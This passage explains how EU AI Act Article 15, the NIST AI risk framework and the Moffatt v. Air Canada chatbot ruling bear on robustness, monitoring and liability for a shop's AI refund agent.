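Several of the controls described above also appear in EU law. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that backup or fail-safe plans may help make a system robust. The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that robustness in machine learning often concerns distribution shift.

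Article 15 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Article 15 will apply from 2 August 2028.

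The Act also requires monitoring of high-risk systems after sale but doesn't prescribe a technique. The cumulative sum test and a simpler count of failures are both options. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so these duties may never apply to it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Pan and colleagues explain its four functions: govern (accountability), map (understanding the context of use), measure (testing and monitoring) and manage (reducing risks). A 2026 NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, adds a four-stage evaluation method in which an organisation states its objectives, builds tests for its own context, applies the measurements and then questions the evidence. The draft could help the shop prepare its assurance case, but it doesn't set an error rate that the agent must meet.

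Companies can be liable for an AI system's mistakes even without a law specifically about AI. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, given on another page of the website, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

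In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

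The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But the same reasoning could apply to the refund agent. If the agent promised a refund that the policy didn't allow, the payment program could block it, but the shop might still have to compensate a customer who had relied on the promise.
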